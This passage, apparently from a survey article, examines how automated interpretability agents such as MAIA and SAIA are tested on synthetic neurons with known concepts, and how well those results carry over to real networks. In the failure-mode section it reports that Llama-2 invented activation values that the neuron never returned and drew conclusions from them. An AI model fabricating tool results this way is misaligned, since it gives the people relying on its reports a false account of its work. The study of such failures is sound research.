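| Both required | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either is enough | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |

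With only five classifiers per rule, SAIA's 80% success rate on the first rule has a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%. Its lead over the MAIA-style agent on that rule is borderline statistically significant, and the difference between SAIA's 80% and 20% success rates could easily be due to chance.

There is still good reason to expect SAIA's check to work better on the first rule. Suppose the attributes are "wooden" and "on a beach", and SAIA concludes that the classifier scores wooden benches higher. It then generates ten images of wooden benches that should score high, two of which happen to be on a beach, and ten of metal benches that should score low, one of which is on a beach.

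| Rule | Wooden benches that score high | Metal benches that score low | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Either is enough | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The incomplete conclusion fails badly when the classifier requires both attributes, which prompts SAIA to look again, but it passes with one error when either attribute is enough, so nothing prompts SAIA to continue. The check would catch the omission only if more of the metal benches were on beaches, and SAIA would have no reason to put them there unless it was already testing whether beaches matter.

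The paper gives a similar explanation, that SAIA probably stops after finding one attribute. This can't explain every failure, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five "either" classifiers. For the bench classifier, it concluded that the preference was for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Many ordinary bench pictures show wooden benches, so nearly all such pictures would score high under the "either" rule. An agent that sees mostly high scores can easily settle on something else the pictures have in common, such as backrests.

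A polysemantic neuron presents the same difficulty. To find a second concept, an agent has to keep testing inputs that its current description predicts won't activate the neuron.

### Recognising the failures

A low score shows that something went wrong, but the log of a run usually shows what. Six failures have recognisable signs.

| Failure | Sign in the log | Way to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The search is too narrow | Nearly every activation is close to zero | Supply two related inputs and run the agent again |
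| The agent stops after one of two concepts | After the first high activation, all new inputs stay on that theme | Supply one input from the second concept |
| The agent misses an exception | No input comes from the exceptional region | Supply an input from that region and see whether the description changes |
| The label is too specific | Details in the description match one picture with an unusually high activation | Test similar pictures without those details |
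| An image tool fails | A picture doesn't match its prompt | Check the pictures by eye or with a separate detector |
| The agent invents outputs | The agent quotes activations that the neuron never returned | Compare its text with a log kept by the neuron's server |

Supplying two related inputs raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.39 to 0.88. If doing so raises a new agent's score by a similar amount, better search tools will help that agent more than a better language model. If the score stays low, the agent has trouble interpreting its evidence or the neuron doesn't match its label.

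When an agent misses an exception, the log can show whether it never tested inputs in that region or tested them and ignored the result. Broader sampling is needed in the first case, but in the second the agent already has the evidence, like the GPT-4 agent that saw an activation of 0.13 for "train" and still wrote "ground transportation vehicles". Telling agents to look for exceptions evidently isn't enough, since Schwettmann and colleagues had told theirs that some inputs might not follow the rule and asked them to describe any that didn't.

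Rott Shaham and colleagues give an example of an overly specific label. MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the neuron's exemplars did, then wrote a description that fit this picture without trying others. Generated pictures are often cleaner than photographs, so such a high activation may reflect the picture's clarity as much as its content. A simple safeguard is to require several different pictures with high activations before the agent adds a detail to its description.

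Faulty image tools can mislead an agent even when its reasoning would be correct for the image it requested. Stable Diffusion, MAIA's image generator, sometimes attached an attribute to the wrong object, so a prompt for a red bus beside a blue car might produce a blue bus. InstructPix2Pix, the editing tool, had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with changes described by their position relative to other objects.

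The image editor was also unreliable at removing objects, so MAIA is instructed to replace an object rather than remove it. Failed removals matter for conditional neurons because the decisive test for a "dog, leash" neuron is a picture of a dog without its leash. If the editor leaves the leash in place, the activation stays high and the agent will conclude that the leash is irrelevant.

SAIA handled a cruder version of this problem well. The researchers replaced half of its image prompts with empty text, which made the generator return unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, then ignored those pictures or edited a real photograph instead. The 80% probably overstates how often SAIA would catch ordinary tool errors, because an unrelated picture is easier to spot than a leash left in the corner of an otherwise correct one.

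Llama-2 often invented outputs. In one published example, the neuron responds to journalism. Before the neuron had returned anything, Llama-2 wrote a single message that listed activations of 0.8 for "dog", 0.6 for "car", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.3 for "house" and concluded that the neuron responds to physical objects. Llama-2's short sessions are consistent with this. Both Llama-2 models averaged 1.4 exchanges with a function, compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4.

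Llama-2 could make some use of real activations. The 70B model scored 0.61 on concept neurons when it got a fixed list of ten inputs with their true outputs, but 0.34 when it had to run its own experiments. The lower score therefore mostly reflects its failure to use the tool. A tester who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the model can't describe neurons.

The same wrong description can result from several of these failures. If an agent writes "dogs" for the "dog, leash" neuron, it may never have tried a dog without a leash, the image editor may have failed to remove the leash, or the agent may have made up the result. Each failure has a different remedy, so a tester should save every input, picture and activation along with the final description.

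## What a result says about neurons in real networks

A method that can't describe a test neuron for "dog" is unlikely to describe a hidden neuron whose concept is harder to put into words, so failure on simple, nameable concepts is strong evidence against a method. Describing the test neurons correctly is evidence that a method will work on the target network only to the extent that the network's neurons resemble them.

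Some invented numbers show how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose a tester gives a method a 50% chance of working on a certain hidden layer, meaning that it would describe most of the layer's neurons correctly. If it works there, it has a 95% chance of passing a test on simple concepts. If it doesn't, it still has a 60% chance, because simple concepts are easier than most of the layer's. Bayes' rule then gives

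P(works | passes) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

P(works | fails) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11

A pass raises the tester's confidence from 50% to 61%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. The table repeats the calculation for two other tests, also with invented numbers.

| Test | Chance of passing if the method works on the layer | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Chance that it works, after a pass | Chance that it works, after a failure |
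|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple concepts | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Concepts like the layer's own | 85% | 20% | 81% | 16% |
| Simple concepts, but some neurons don't match their labels | 70% | 45% | 61% | 35% |

Passing the test is much more informative when the test neurons are more realistic. Faulty test neurons may cause a good method to fail, so a failure on them is less informative.

A method's failure on synthetic neurons is also evidence that it will fail on real ones only if the tester ran it the way people will use it. For example, GPT-3.5 scored low on FIND's concept neurons mostly because it had to find its own words to test. Someone describing a real neuron can usually supply exemplars, so the low score is weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 would do with them.

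### How real neurons differ from test neurons

Many real neurons respond to things that have no short name. *NeuronScope* describes one in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that responds to common words with altered spelling, strings of letters that resemble no word, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. A builder could not make a synthetic version of this neuron by typing a phrase into a detector, and two careful people might disagree about which strings count.

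Descriptions of neurons in real networks tend to be vague, which makes them hard to test. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. One neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items", and the related items might be pizza toppings or all Italian food. If the neuron stays at zero on "lasagne", nobody can say whether the description was wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might suit explanations better, since its statements have fixed meanings.

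Real neurons can also respond to more concepts than test neurons do. The synthetic neurons in FIND and in MAIA's set respond to one or two. *NeuronScope* reports averages from 2.2 to 5.5 per neuron, depending on the model and layer. If a neuron's concepts are equally common, a description that names just one of them covers half of the activating inputs when there are two concepts and a fifth when there are five.

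However, those averages may be too high. The paper studies the 200 neurons in each layer that activate most often, and these may respond to more concepts than most. It also counts groups of similar descriptions, and the groups can overlap. For one neuron it lists six groups, all about programming, and three of them involve comments or the "#" symbol.

Low and middle activations also matter more in a real network than in FIND, whose neurons mostly return values close to 0 or 1. In the first layer of ResNet-152, Rott Shaham and colleagues found that pictures meant to be neutral produced almost half the average activation of pictures meant to activate the neurons. Later layers receive all these values. An activation of 0.3 on 10,000 inputs adds up to 3,000, while an activation of 5 on ten inputs adds up to 50, so a description of the top exemplars may leave out most of what the neuron passes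 on.

Some description methods skip neurons without a clear peak. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* divides a neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation and keeps the neuron only if the ratio is high enough. This is a reasonable way to avoid inventing concepts, but the results don't cover the neurons it removes.

Finally, a synthetic neuron that is a stand-alone function has no effect on any output. Oikarinen and colleagues divide a network into the part that leads up to a neuron and the part that follows it. Most descriptions cover only the first part, stating which inputs raise the neuron's activation. Others state how the activation affects the output, which can involve a different concept. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "New" and make the network more likely to write "York". A stand-alone synthetic neuron can test only whether a method finds "New", but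 a planted unit can also test whether it finds the effect on "York", if the tester knows the unit's causal role.

### The same describers on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA, MILAN and human experts on real neurons as well as synthetic ones. They sampled 100 neurons from each of three image networks: ResNet-152, DINO (a transformer trained without labels) and CLIP's image encoder. The experts described a quarter of these neurons.

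Without correct answers, the researchers had to score the descriptions by how well they predicted activations:

1. For each description of a neuron, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral pictures. Three descriptions gave 42 prompts in all.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 matched each description with the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
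3. An image generator drew the pictures, and the researchers recorded the neuron's activation on them.

The table gives the average activation on the best-fitting pictures, then on the worst-fitting ones. A good description has a high value followed by a low one.

| Layer, from early to late in each network | Neurons | MAIA | MILAN | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, conv. 1 | 10 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
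| ResNet-152, res. 1 | 15 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, res. 2 | 20 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| ResNet-152, res. 3 | 25 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, res. 4 | 30 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| DINO, MLP 9 | 25 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 3.50 / −1.15 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
| DINO, MLP 11 | 25 | −1.41 / −1.84 | −1.56 / −1.94 | −0.61 / −2.49 |
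| CLIP, res. 1 | 10 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.92 / 2.16 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP, res. 4 | 40 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

MAIA clearly beats MILAN in the last blocks of ResNet-152 and CLIP and in DINO's MLP 9. In ResNet-152's first layer they are level, at 7.28 and 7.23, and MAIA has no real lead in the next three blocks either. Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of synthetic neurons in 73% of trials, but that preference doesn't carry over to every layer of a real network. This is probably because the synthetic neurons have concepts such as "frog" and "truck", which resemble those of late layers. Depth isn't the whole explanation, though, because the lead also nearly vanishes in MLP 11, the deepest DINO layer tested.

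In ResNet-152's res. 1 and res. 2, none of the describers did well. The best-fitting pictures activated the neurons hardly more than the worst-fitting ones, and with the experts' descriptions, the best-fitting pictures activated them less. These neurons may have no good description in words, or the image generator may be bad at drawing the fine textures they respond to. A test on nameable concepts could not have revealed this, since every neuron in it has a description that works.

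The figures for each layer are rough. The table has no error ranges, the experts' values are based on about four neurons in res. 1 and seven or eight in res. 4, and neurons with large activations dominate each average. Because all the prompts come from the three descriptions, a concept that every describer missed appears in the pictures only by accident. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure mainly compares describers with each other.

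The paper's summary for DINO also seems to contain an error. It gives MAIA's average on the worst-fitting pictures as 0.54, but the values for the individual layers average −0.22. Using −0.22 raises the difference between MAIA's two averages from 1.39, almost the same as MILAN's 1.35, to 2.15, which puts MAIA clearly ahead.

### Whether rankings carry over

On synthetic neurons, MAIA and the experts both beat MILAN, and neither is clearly better than the other. The results on real neurons are similar. MAIA's average on the best-fitting pictures is higher than MILAN's in all three networks, while the experts' average is higher than MAIA's in ResNet-152, level with it in DINO and slightly lower in CLIP.

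This agreement is weak evidence that rankings on synthetic neurons hold for real ones. The synthetic results supported only one firm prediction, that MILAN would come last, and this would happen by chance one time in three. Even a complete ranking of three describers would match an unrelated ranking one time in 6, compared with one in 24 for four describers and one in 120 for five. MAIA and the experts also used the same tools, which MILAN lacked, so the result may only show that running experiments helps on both kinds of neuron.

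*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* compares more methods, but its neurons with known labels are the output units of a classifier. For neurons in the layer before the output, it measures how often pictures generated from a description strongly activate the neuron described. Its own method is SIEVE. Other recent methods for image networks include DnD, WWW and FALCON.

| Method | Similarity to class name, output layer | Activation rate, layer before |
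|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | 0.791 | 86% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.787 | 58% |
| WWW | 0.771 | 50% |
| DnD | 0.760 | 51% |
| MILAN | 0.719 | 46% |
| Network Dissection | 0.707 | 45% |
| FALCON | 0.703 | 46% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Leaving out SIEVE, which uses the activation rate to choose its descriptions, lowers the correlation to 0.77. So the order is fairly similar in these two layers, but the size of the differences isn't.

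This is an easy case for transfer, because the layers are adjacent in one network and the concepts in both are close to things people have names for. The activation rate also can't detect descriptions that are too narrow. The comparison doesn't show that a ranking on "frog" and "truck" would hold in the first layer, or that a ranking on FIND's words would hold in a language model.

### GPT-4's most confident descriptions

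Huang and colleagues tested 300 high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. For each description, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit it and to write a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid.

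Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the words that fit the description did not activate the neuron, and half of the tokens that activated it did not fit the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to colour words did not activate on "magenta" but did activate in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. In another set of examples, the description covered words for small effects, such as "negligible" and "minor", but the neuron also activated on "drastic" and "major".

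The descriptions were still informative. Their average F1-score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. But GPT-4's score was almost useless for telling good descriptions from bad ones, since its correlation with F1 was only 0.1. This may be partly because all 300 descriptions had GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8, so the scores varied little.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons together matched a description better than one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the neurons' activations and predicts whether the text fits the description.

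| Neurons given to the probe | F1, neurons with similar descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Sixteen neurons chosen at random did almost as well as sixteen chosen using the descriptions. Information about a concept is apparently spread over much of a layer. A synthetic neuron can't reproduce this, because it holds all the information about its concept by itself.

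The researchers then tested causal effects by running GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replacing a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They did this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with two tasks for each. In each task, they changed larger and larger groups of neurons that GPT-4 had linked to the concept. About 27% of all descriptions fell under these four concepts.

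They compared these neurons with two other groups of the same size, one chosen at random and one chosen because its activations followed the concept closely on the test inputs. On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 had picked out had about as much effect as random ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones but far less than the neurons with closely matching activations. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons produced 80% of the layer's causal effect, so groups with a strong effect existed, but the descriptions didn't lead to them.

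Replacing the activation of a single neuron didn't change the model's behaviour on any task, but that alone doesn't prove a description wrong. If 200 neurons encode the year, replacing the activation of one will rarely change the answer, even if "responds to years" describes its inputs perfectly. The comparison between groups of equal size is stronger evidence, because redundancy affects all the groups.

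These results concern a language model from 2019 and descriptions from 2023, so they can't establish the error rate of newer methods. The two procedures would still work on any model whose activations a tester can read and change.

### Findings with no answer key

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tests SAIA on simulated classifiers and then on two trained models. One is CLIP, where the score is the similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". The other is a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving scenes.

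SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists and on classrooms to recognise teachers. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and gives higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. The paper tests each conclusion by generating pictures with and without the attribute, and in its examples the scores are higher when the attribute is present.

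This supports the conclusions as predictions but doesn't show that they identify the right attribute. Generated pedestrians on crosswalks may also be larger, more upright or less hidden by parked cars, and any of these could raise the score. A tester could check by editing the crosswalk out of a photograph and leaving the pedestrian unchanged. The paper also shows selected examples and gives no overall success rate for the two models.

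On simulated classifiers where either of two attributes was enough to trigger a response, SAIA named both in only one case out of five, so its conclusion about laboratories may be correct but incomplete. CLIP might respond just as strongly to a scientist in a field with measuring equipment, and SAIA would probably have stopped before testing such an image.

Another way to check a description without knowing the neuron's true concept is to use the description in a practical task. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed mostly appeared with one kind of background in training, but the pairings changed in the test pictures, so a network that had learned to rely on the backgrounds would make mistakes.

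They selected the 50 most informative neurons in the final layer with a standard statistical method and had MAIA judge which ones responded to a breed regardless of background. MAIA kept 22. A simple classifier trained on those 22, with the same unbalanced pictures, was right on 83.7% of the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by the statistical method. With balanced training pictures, which MAIA never had, the statistical method reached 86.5%.

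MAIA's judgements must have contained some information about the neurons, or accuracy would hardly have been eight points higher than with a selection of the same size. They could still have been wrong about several of the 22. The result also comes from only one network and one dataset, and the paper gives no error range for it.

### Neurons with no single correct description

Oikarinen and colleagues object to comparing descriptions with a single "correct" text because many real neurons may not have one. Some are polysemantic, and others respond to things like specific graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring how well a description of such a neuron matches its activations.

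The objection is convincing for learned neurons. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to striped fur, weakly to fences and faintly to piano keys. "Striped fur" describes the strongest activations. "Parallel light and dark bands" covers more inputs but also fits many that leave the neuron inactive. A list of all three kinds of input is accurate but long. The best description depends on what the reader wants to use it for.

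A test with known concepts doesn't need the assumption, however, because it evaluates the method on neurons that were built to have a correct description. Similarly, opticians test eyesight with printed letters because they know what the letters are, not because most things people look at are letters.

But the reply doesn't settle how useful the test is. If only one neuron in ten in the target layer has a short correct description, a perfect score on single-concept neurons shows a skill that the method will rarely need there. The test may even favour the wrong methods, since a method that always returns a neat phrase will score well and mislead people about the other nine neurons. Test builders can reduce this problem by including neurons with several concepts of different strengths and some with no concept at all.

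### How newer methods are checked

Recent papers still often rely on predictive scores alone. *NeuronScope* improves each of a neuron's descriptions over up to five rounds and, as Bills and colleagues did, scores them by how well activations simulated from them correlate with real activations. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.66 across three models and twelve layers.

The improvement rounds raised these scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. This is partly expected, because each round generates eight candidates and keeps the one that scores highest on the same kind of measure. The paper compares the method numerically only with a version that lacks these rounds. For other methods, it prints descriptions side by side.

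A known answer would help in judging some of those descriptions. An older method describes one neuron as responding to American cities such as Corvallis and Fort Collins, often in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* gives the same neuron three descriptions: the name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and all towns worldwide. Rolla is a town, so these are one concept at three levels of breadth. A predictive score can rank them only on the texts in the sample. With a test neuron for "American university towns", a tester could see at once whether the method tends to split one concept into several.

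An early draft describes another neuron as responding to words like "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. The method may have removed a mistake or lost a real concept, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train language models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, using existing descriptions from the website Neuronpedia as the correct answers. For 1,550 features held out of training, a language model judged how closely each new description matched the existing one. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to describe its own features scored 76 out of 100.

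The existing descriptions, which served as the labels, scored 43.3 at predicting activations, and the best trained model's descriptions scored 45.6, with standard errors of about 0.8. If the labels were ground truth, no description would score higher than they do. The model's slightly higher score suggests that some labels are worse than the descriptions they were used to grade. The 76 therefore measures agreement with an earlier method, and some of the missing 24 points may come from cases where the new description was better.

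A synthetic neuron couldn't fix this, because these models take the feature's direction as input instead of exemplars. The direction is the list of numbers that represents the feature inside Llama, and Li and colleagues insert it in place of a word. A synthetic neuron is a stand-alone function, so it has no such direction. Testing this kind of method requires planting a unit in a network that the model can learn to describe.

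### A combined procedure

Someone who wants to use a description method on a particular layer can combine known-concept tests with tests on the layer itself.

1. **Sample the target layer.** Draw about 50 neurons at random, including those that rarely activate or have no clear peak. For each, record how often it activates, its typical activation on random inputs, and how many unrelated groups its exemplars seem to form.

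2. **Build test neurons that match the sample.** Use the same mix of concept counts and include some neurons with no concept, for which the right answer is that no short description fits. To make the activations realistic, run the test neuron and a real neuron on the same number of inputs. Then replace the test neuron's highest activation with the real neuron's highest, its second highest with the real neuron's second highest, and so on. This keeps the order of the inputs, and therefore the label, but gives the test neuron a realistic range of low and middle values. For a method that reads weights or directions, use planted units.

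3. **Report scores by complexity.** In the invented example below, the method's average on the test suite is 70%. Weighted by the mix in the target layer, it is only 42%.

| Concepts per neuron | Described correctly | Share of test suite | Share of target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Two | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Three or more | 10% | 10% | 40% |

4. **Test predictions on the real neurons.** Measure precision on inputs written to fit each description and recall on existing inputs that activate the neuron, as Huang and colleagues did. Run at least four methods on the same neurons, so that a match between the rankings on test neurons and real ones means something.

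5. **Test causal effects separately.** Replace the activations of neurons that share a description and see whether the output changes as the description implies. Compare the result with random neurons and with neurons whose activations follow the concept most closely. A description that fails this test may still be right about which inputs activate the neuron, so the tester should report the two results side by side.

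6. **State what remains untested.** List the layers outside the sample and the concepts for which nobody could build a test neuron, such as radial patterns or odd runs of letters. If the tester ran fewer than four methods, the report should also say that it is unknown whether their ranking carries over to the target layer.
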